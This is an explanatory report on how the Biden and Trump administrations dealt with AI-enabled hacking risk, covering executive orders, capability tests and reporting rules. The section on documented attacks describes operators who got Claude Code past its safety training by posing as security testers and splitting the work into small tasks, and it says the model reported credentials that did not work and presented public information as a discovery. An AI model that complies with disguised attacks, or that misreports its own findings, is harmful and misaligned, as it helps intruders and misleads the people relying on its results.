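# How the Biden and Trump administrations dealt with cybersecurity risks from advanced AI models

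## What can AI models do for hackers, and what can a president do about it?

Advanced AI models can read and write computer code, so they can find mistakes in software and write programs that exploit them. This helps both people who break into computer systems and people who protect them. Joe Biden, US president from 2021 to 2025, signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. In June 2026 he signed his own order, under which developers may choose to show the government certain models before release.

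Both presidents were concerned mainly with frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time. A model is made up of numbers called weights, which are produced by training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back.

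### How an attack proceeds, and what AI saves

Most intrusions start with reconnaissance. The attacker lists the target's computers that can be reached from the internet and works out what software each one runs. This takes more time than skill, and an AI agent (a model that can use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) can do it for many targets at once.

Next the attacker needs a way in. A stolen password or a badly configured server is often enough. Otherwise, the attacker can use a known flaw that the target has not repaired, or look for a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Finding one means reading a great deal of code, or feeding a program strange inputs until it fails and then working out why. Few people do this well and their time is expensive, so a capable model reduces both the skill and the money an attacker needs.

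To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, the code or method that turns it into a break-in. Writing one takes trial and error, because many flaws crash a program without giving anyone control of it. Models shorten this work for both old and new flaws. When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they race to exploit it before customers install the fix. By October 2025, the time defenders had left had shrunk to days in some cases, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the science.

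*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, lists the usual steps an attacker takes once inside a network: establishing a lasting foothold, obtaining passwords and other credentials, gaining higher privileges, and moving "laterally" from machine to machine until the attacker controls the network. Spies and thieves then have to read what they have copied to find the valuable parts. All of this used to need a team, and AI helps here mostly by saving labour.

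*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) describes a likely change it calls "capability packaging": skilled people build AI-based services that write fraudulent emails, adapt public exploits and guide a customer through a network, and less skilled people pay for them. This doesn't turn every petty criminal into an expert, but it is still worrying because cybercrime already grows through services and reuse.

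### Why defenders want the same models

A software maker that runs the same search on its own code can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. The search looks much the same whoever runs it, so a rule that forbade models from finding flaws would also stop defenders from using them this way.

There is evidence that the defensive use works. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that his colleague Ollie Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their software.

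But a patch protects nobody until someone installs it. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations, Matthew Ferren argued that finding flaws is often the easy part for defenders. School districts and water plants struggle to apply fixes consistently, and many are at greater risk from basic security lapses than from any flaw an AI might discover.

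Defenders also risk more than attackers do when an AI tool makes a mistake. An attacker whose software crashes a server can move to another target, but a hospital that lets an AI agent reconfigure its network could lose the use of that network. David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expects attackers to gain more, at least in the short term, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* had described the balance between attackers and defenders as unclear.

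### What the models could do in 2023 and in 2025

Trump's officials dealt with AI models that were much better at hacking than the ones Biden's officials dealt with. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023, sorts its hacking tests by the experience a human would need to pass them. In late 2023, about when Biden signed his order, models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with under a year's experience. By 2025 the best models averaged 50%, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That year the institute also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience.

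As a second measure, the institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

These were mostly self-contained puzzles. On a "cyber range", a practice network where an attack must succeed at several stages in a row, models in 2025 increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the next two. But the published scores may understate what a determined attacker could get from a model, because the institute raised one model's score on a set of tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by improving the software around it.

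Progress then sped up. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, using a stricter standard of 80% success, and that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat that trend. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest practice network in every completed run. That network has stronger security controls than the earlier ones, and its builders left no deliberate way in. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer can get from them.

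Biden's 2023 order dealt largely with hacking abilities that AI models were forecast to gain, while by mid-2026 Trump's officials faced abilities that had been measured. The UK institute suggested that hacking skill may be emerging as a by-product of general gains in reasoning, coding and autonomy. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) uses this to argue that limits on one company's model gain governments less time than they hope.

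### Documented attacks

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. A group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. The operators got around the model's safety training by posing as employees of security firms doing legitimate tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

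In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work overall. The attackers used mostly ordinary open-source tools. Claude also reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything.

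The company inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the pace and volume of requests, and it can see only how its own product was used. It is the only source for the case and names no victims.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had combined software frameworks designed for authorised security testing, most prominently Artex, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that the attacks were fast, exhaustive and inexpensive, but easy to detect because they were noisy. It also found that they exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

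The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" here means AI; a Trump executive order directs agencies to use the term.) The bureau warned that since at least October, attackers had used Artex and similar frameworks against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, and had automated phases from reconnaissance to data theft. These attacks tend to chain many small configuration mistakes. The FBI advised organisations to let their systems revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with human review afterwards. It did not identify the attackers or the US agencies they targeted, as Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. In the same week, the US cyber defence agency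 CISA reported responding to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

The two warnings used the words "numerous" and "marked" but gave no figures. At the start of November, British officials had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the flood of newly discovered flaws. That is consistent with the later warnings, because the attackers in the autumn were mostly exploiting old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, faster than before.

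### What a president can do without a new law

Congress has not passed a law that requires a licence to release an AI model, so a president who wants to act has to use older powers that Congress did not design for such models.

A president can use an executive order to make federal agencies test models, write rules or change what they buy. An order cannot impose duties on private companies without authority from a statute, and it cannot provide new funding. Trump's June 2026 order relies on existing appropriations, which leaves the funding of some of its tasks unclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The next president can also revoke an order by signing another.

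The Defense Production Act of 1950 is one statute that can give a president's order legal force. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize government contracts needed for national defence, and lets the government demand information from industry. Biden based his reporting requirements for AI developers on it. The act sets up no system for approving new products, so it is a much stronger basis for asking a developer what it has built than for forbidding a release.

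Export controls are a stronger tool. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It can impose that requirement on a single company immediately through an "is informed" letter, without public rulemaking. The controls also cover deemed exports, the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. They do not formally bar an American company from serving American citizens, but they can have that effect. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company cut off every customer. Export rules generally do not cover already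 published software, which limits their use against open-weight models.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Presidents have used it to freeze the assets of foreign hackers. The act gives presidents little power over purely domestic sales, and it exempts much of the trade in information.

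The government can use its purchasing power without an emergency, by writing conditions into its contracts or refusing to buy. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ferren noted that the Pentagon then kept using the company's models while it struggled to find a replacement, which suggests that the government's leverage as a buyer is also limited.

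That leaves voluntary agreements, which companies can refuse without legal penalty. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but did not cover every frontier developer. Ferren expects companies to cooperate with Trump's scheme, if only to avoid stricter rules. RUSI questions whether the scheme is really voluntary, since a company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk has little freedom to refuse. The European Union has a statute that lets its AI Office demand information and evaluate general-purpose models.

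### The agencies and the main dates

These powers and tasks are spread over several agencies:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and houses the government's main civilian AI testing body.
- That body began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and since June 2025 has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
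- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, runs export controls.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and defends national security systems.
- The Treasury leads the clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws that Trump's 2026 order created.
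- The National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House.
- The FBI investigates computer crime.

| Date | Administration | Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| November 2023 | Biden | The Commerce Department announces AISI |
| August 2024 | Biden | AISI signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
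| January 2025 | Biden | BIS issues a rule on exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| May 2025 | Trump | The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the January export rule |
| June 2025 | Trump | AISI becomes CAISI |
| February 2026 | Trump | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
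| 2 June 2026 | Trump | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump | Trump issues a memorandum to speed up the use of AI for national security |
| 12 June 2026 | Trump | The Commerce Department restricts access to two Anthropic models, and reverses itself in under three weeks |

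## How did each administration describe the danger?

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the government a legal definition of a dangerous model. Section 3(k) uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. The model is trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision, which means it learns by predicting parts of the data without labels from people. It also performs very well, or would after an easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

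Section 3(k) gives three examples of such tasks. The first is making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many possible targets. The third is evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment. The words "such as" introduce the list, so other dangers could count too.

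Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to block the dangerous uses. The clause made sense because safeguards change what a model will do for a customer but do not remove the underlying ability, and people get around them, as the operators who misused Claude Code in 2025 did.

The definition in section 3(k) was vague about how capable a model had to be. It used the terms "high levels of performance" and "powerful" without giving a score or test for deciding whether a particular model qualified. This mattered little for hacking in October 2023, because no model was then close to qualifying on its hacking ability.

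Hacking was also a small part of Biden's order, which opened with a list of harms that included fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. The order then set out eight principles. The first, that AI "must be safe and secure", covered cybersecurity along with biotechnology and critical infrastructure. Other principles dealt with workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Even the order's definition of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, covered "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as misuse. So when Biden's officials spoke of safe AI, they could mean software that did not help build a bioweapon or software that did not discriminate against job applicants.

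### Trump's first year

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so its definition of a dangerous model no longer applied. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In it, he called for the United States to keep its dominance in AI and directed his staff to write a plan for doing so.

That plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), came out in July and said Trump had revoked Biden's order because it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The complaint was at least partly about what the order might lead to. Trump's advisers made the same argument in May 2026 against a draft order from their own administration.

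Between the revocation and the plan, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said his subject was "AI opportunity" and not safety, the theme of an earlier summit. His four main points concerned American technology as the world's standard, light regulation, freedom from ideological bias, and jobs. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".

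But Vance did describe AI as dangerous if adversaries had it. He promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He also warned other countries that authoritarian governments sell cheap technology to get inside their buyers' information infrastructure. Near the end he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, which was dangerous or useful depending on who held it. Safety concerns did not all "go out the window", he added, "but focus matters".

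Under section 3(k) of Biden's executive order, a model was dangerous because of what it could do, whoever owned it. In Vance's view, the danger depended mainly on the owner, and an American lead was itself a protection.

### What the Action Plan contained on hacking

The Action Plan gave the government a role in promoting security almost a year before Trump's June 2026 order. Some later commentary nevertheless gives the impression that the administration had no interest in AI-enabled hacking until 2026. For example, the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026), a commentary on the order, said the White House "now acknowledges" a role for government in promoting security.

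Most of the plan is about winning the AI race. Its first policy heading calls for removing "red tape", and it leaves the choice between open-weight and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". Two later passages deal directly with cyber risk. One, in a section on critical infrastructure, predicts that as models improve at coding, their usefulness for "both cyber offense and defense will expand". The other, in a separate section, warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" and lists cyberattacks first, before chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

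They then recommended several measures:

- CAISI, the testing body that had just received its new name, should evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers.
- CAISI should also examine foreign models for backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure.
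- Federal agencies should recruit leading AI researchers, so that the government could keep doing such evaluations.

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, also highlighted a proposal for CISA to update its incident response guides to cover AI systems.

The plan gave a new reason for testing American models. It said that because the United States was ahead, the risks of its models were "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Testing an American model was therefore partly a way for officials to learn what a Chinese one may soon be able to do. Biden's order had mostly presented testing as a way to find and reduce a system's risks before anyone used it. The same test can serve both purposes, which helps explain why the testing body survived the change of president.

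Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, welcomed the passage on frontier risks on the day the plan appeared. But Bullock (2025) cautioned in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. That caution was fair, because the plan consisted of recommendations, and its cyber passages set no deadlines and required nothing of developers. They also placed the danger in the "near future", and Anthropic detected the espionage campaign only about two months later.

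The Trump administration's 2025 policy documents recognised AI cyber risk, so it is more defensible to criticise the administration for giving the risk a low priority than for ignoring it. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was one of the three officials who signed the plan. Ten months later he helped to stop an order on the same risk, which suggests that he objected more to government review of models than to the idea that they could be dangerous.

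### April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The company reported that, at a user's direction, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. It said the model could also chain vulnerabilities, combining several flaws into one attack that none of them would allow alone. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank, quotes or summarises these claims.

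Anthropic instead gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to use for defence by finding flaws in important software before anyone else did. The company worked with the federal government on this, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that Anthropic had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with officials before the announcement.

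Anthropic's description of Mythos closely matches the second example in Biden's definition, which is the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws across a wide range of targets. The definition's safeguards clause would also have applied. But the definition had stopped being in force more than fourteen months before the model arrived.

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked Anthropic's description of Mythos against the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, which put it about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

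A software maker mostly needs help finding flaws to repair, though a working exploit can show which ones are urgent. An attacker needs to find a flaw and exploit it, and can start from the many known flaws that remain unrepaired. If Epoch is right, the evidence for the jump was clearest in exploiting flaws, which helps attackers more. That supports Anthropic's decision to restrict access, but it makes the defensive benefit of Glasswing harder to judge from public evidence. The gain was seven months, so other developers were likely to catch up fairly soon.

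### The banks and a second model

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The *Yale Journal on Regulation* reported that five bank chiefs attended, all from banks that regulators consider important to the stability of the financial system.

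The press called the meeting urgent, but Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, made it sound more routine when he confirmed it on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bankers "were in town for meetings that day" and that Bessent and Powell took them through the cyber risks. Both accounts can be true, but it was unusual for the country's two leading financial officials to brief bank chiefs about a single software product, especially one made by a company the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

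The meeting also influenced the June order, which gave Bessent's department the lead in coordinating the repair of software flaws. Bessent had become one of the main advocates of a government role, and CSIS attributed the choice of his department partly to his early work with banks and developers.

OpenAI soon followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which CSIS considered similar to Mythos in its abilities. OpenAI previewed it to selected companies and government agencies through its own programme, Daybreak. Officials could no longer treat the problem as limited to one company. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the second model added to concern in Washington about how fast these abilities were advancing. In both cases the company, not the government, had decided who could use the model.

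### "Just like an FDA drug"

On 6 May Hassett went much further than any earlier Trump official. He told Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order that would require future models to go through a process if they might create vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies would release these models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

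A company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective, and get the agency's approval, before selling it. Applied to AI, that would mean a licence for every covered model, with the burden of proof on the developer. Biden's order had contained no such system. Hassett also used the word "safe", which Vance had set aside fifteen months earlier.

Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026) treated the comparison as a description of the approach under consideration. Hassett may have meant it more loosely, since he said "possibly" and the draft that leaked two weeks later ruled out licensing. According to CSIS, the idea had by then met resistance from the technology industry and other parts of the White House.

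Anonymous White House sources told Politico that Trump's advisers had split into three camps, according to LaCasse's summary in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Sacks wanted as little interference with innovation as possible. He had left his White House post in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos because he feared that foreign adversaries would turn them into weapons. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Bessent wanted a middle course, in which companies would voluntarily give the government a first look.

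Republicans outside the White House disagreed as well, so the dispute of May 2026 took place largely within one party. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders wrote to the president, urging him to sign the order and increase oversight of "potentially dangerous" models. The German Marshall Fund quoted their objection to letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described a gap between the technology executives around Trump and much of his movement, which favoured regulation.

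### The cancelled signing

Trump planned to sign the order on Thursday 21 May with technology executives around him. The day before, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that it would set up voluntary testing but postpone deciding what to do if the tests showed a model to be dangerous. The leaked text supports her report, since it described how the government would get access to a model but not what would follow from a bad result.

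Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due. Sacks, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's chief executive Elon Musk had each spoken with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of its sources explained the delay by saying Trump "just hates regulation" and the order was "just something doomers wanted". ("Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe.) Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He said the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

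Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cited Politico's report that Sacks had argued that companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory.

The first point was largely correct. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all had agreements with CAISI to test models before release. But these agreements also weaken the second point, because a review that companies already accepted in some form was unlikely to make them lose their lead over China. A 90-day wait could have done more harm, because developers were releasing new models every few months. The third point is hard to refute, since any voluntary scheme creates staff and procedures that a later compulsory one could use. The most the draft could do in response was state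 that it authorised no licensing.

It is less clear who or what changed Trump's mind. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credited Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, and added that they had sympathisers among the vice president's staff and on the National Economic Council, which Hassett directed. PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing the administration to shelve the order. Politico also offered a more trivial explanation, that several leading chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous people with an interest in the outcome. Trump's own explanation is on record and fits the accounts of Sacks's argument, so it is probably the best guide.

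The industry was divided over the order. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor. Some of the industry's objections were practical. An industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws when CISA and NIST usually did it. The source also wondered whether a 90-day government review would stop developers from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

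### From 90 days to 30

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs little from the leaked draft of twelve days earlier. Under the draft, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days. It also named the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, where the draft had named only the director.

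Most of the remaining text is identical or nearly identical in the two versions. The draft already barred reading the order as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so Trump's visitors did not win that concession in May. The draft also had the opening line, which credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* pointed out that both versions exclude the "FDA for AI" that some officials had discussed. Hassett's idea was therefore dropped during drafting, before 21 May, and not because of the executives' calls.

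The executives won two months, but Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) argued that the core of the draft survived, including classified government review of frontier models. This is right about the structure, but a third of the time is a real loss for testers who have to learn how to get the most out of an unfamiliar model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

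Commentators disagreed about how much the administration had moved. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw a fundamental change from a hands-off approach. CSIS saw very little change, because the scheme was voluntary and mostly extended companies' existing practices to more agencies. The German Marshall Fund took a middle position. It attributed the shift to both Mythos and the November midterm elections, since polls showed that voters viewed AI unfavourably.

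Cameron's judgement is hard to defend, because the administration had already used its Action Plan to propose testing frontier models for cyber risk. But CSIS gives too little weight to the new requirement that Trump's officials set a threshold of hacking ability above which a model would become a "covered frontier model", with the NSA's director deciding which models had passed it. This was the first time since January 2025 that a president had told agencies to define which models were dangerous.

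The timing suggests that Mythos mattered more than the elections. Polls and election dates would have given Trump a reason to act on AI, but they do not explain why the order is about software flaws when voters worried more about jobs and data centres. The elections may help explain why he returned to the order so soon after cancelling it.

### From "safety" to "security"

Biden's order had the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title. Trump officials increasingly chose "security", as when they renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, but they never stopped using "safety". In the June 2026 order, Trump promised rapid deployment of "the best and most secure technology". The matching sentence in the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has "the best and safest tech". The lists of dangers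 changed more than the vocabulary, which alone is a poor guide to policy.

| Danger | Biden's order, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking with AI | One of three examples | Listed as a risk of frontier models | Main subject |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | One of three examples | Listed as a risk of frontier models | Absent |
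| Evasion of human control | One of three examples | Not in the list of frontier risks, but "control" is a research goal | Absent |
| Discrimination | A matter of civil rights | Replaced by concern about "ideological bias" | Absent |

Hacking is the only danger that remained prominent throughout, and by 2026 it had become the main one. The Congressional Research Service said the June order treated AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which is close to what Biden's officials meant by "dual-use". Both presidents also relied on the idea that a model's abilities can make it dangerous before anyone misuses it.

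The White House deliberately dropped social harms first, telling NIST in the Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. This had little effect on cybersecurity, and it may have made the remaining work easier to defend in a Republican administration. The June order's omission of biological and chemical weapons is less significant than it looks, because the order was about cybersecurity and the Action Plan's passage on those weapons had not been withdrawn.

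Trump's order also dropped the safeguards clause. Trump told agencies to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models, but the order does not specify whether they should test a model with its safeguards on or off, which makes a large difference to the result. The agencies may have settled this sensibly in their benchmarks, but the benchmarks are classified.

Biden's third example, evasion of human control, has no counterpart in the June order. Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, including through AI agents. That provision applies to people who intend a break-in or at least start one. The order contains no instruction about a model that breaks into a system on its own and hides what it did.

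## What did the Biden administration make AI and cloud companies report?

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 contained two mandatory schemes that dealt with hacking. One required American developers of very large AI models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security and test results. The other was to require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report foreign customers who trained large models and to make sure that resellers abroad checked who their customers were. Neither scheme let the government stop a company from releasing a model, and Commerce seems to have collected information only under the first.

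### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to impose reporting duties on any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general model that could seriously endanger security. The duties also applied to companies that showed an intent to develop one. Each company had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
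- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer

Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster, a group of linked machines that can train advanced AI models, had to report its location and computing power.

The questions about tests dealt with hacking more directly than those about weights, which concerned theft. Biden had told NIST to write guidance on red-team testing. Until NIST did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could find software flaws and develop exploits for them. They also had to report tests on biological weapons, on the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself.

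This interim rule covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run. A company that had never tested its model for hacking had nothing to report, which gave developers wary of disclosure a small incentive to test less.

A developer that reported alarming results could still have released the model the next day. Section 4.2(a) imposed no waiting period, gave officials no right to object, and did not require developers to report results before release. The report would have warned officials, who could then have pressed the company to delay the release, prepared defenders, or considered a stronger power such as export controls.

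### One survey and a plan for quarterly notices

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Major AI developers and computing providers had answered by September, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

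The Defense Production Act generally bars officials from publishing what companies report under it, and BIS did not release the answers. The public therefore does not know how many companies replied, or whether any described a model that could write working exploits. That makes it hard to judge how useful the survey was.

BIS wanted to follow this single survey with regular reporting, and published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above a set size, or planned to start one within six months. The same requirement would have applied to large computing clusters. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete reply and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing further to report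 would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

Under this schedule, BIS would have learned early that a model existed, but not necessarily what it could do. If a developer sent its April notice, finished testing in May and released the model in June, its next notice would have been due on 15 July. Its answers to the questions that followed could have arrived in mid-August, two months after the release, and those months would have been the most important ones if the model was good at hacking.

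The proposal set no penalties of its own, but the Defense Production Act makes it a crime to wilfully withhold required information, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would have been negligible for a company that could afford to train such a model, though executives might have taken the prison term more seriously.

### Which models the threshold covered

Before training a model, developers know roughly how much computing power they will use, but they can't be sure how good the model will be at hacking. Biden's order therefore used a computing power threshold until the Commerce Department could define something better. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

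A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, or about six in total.

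Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so its developer had to report it. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold, so its developer did not have to report it.

The way operations were counted could determine whether a model near the threshold had to be reported. BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If it had counted them as one, the trillion-parameter model would have come to 6 × 10^25 operations, below the reporting threshold.

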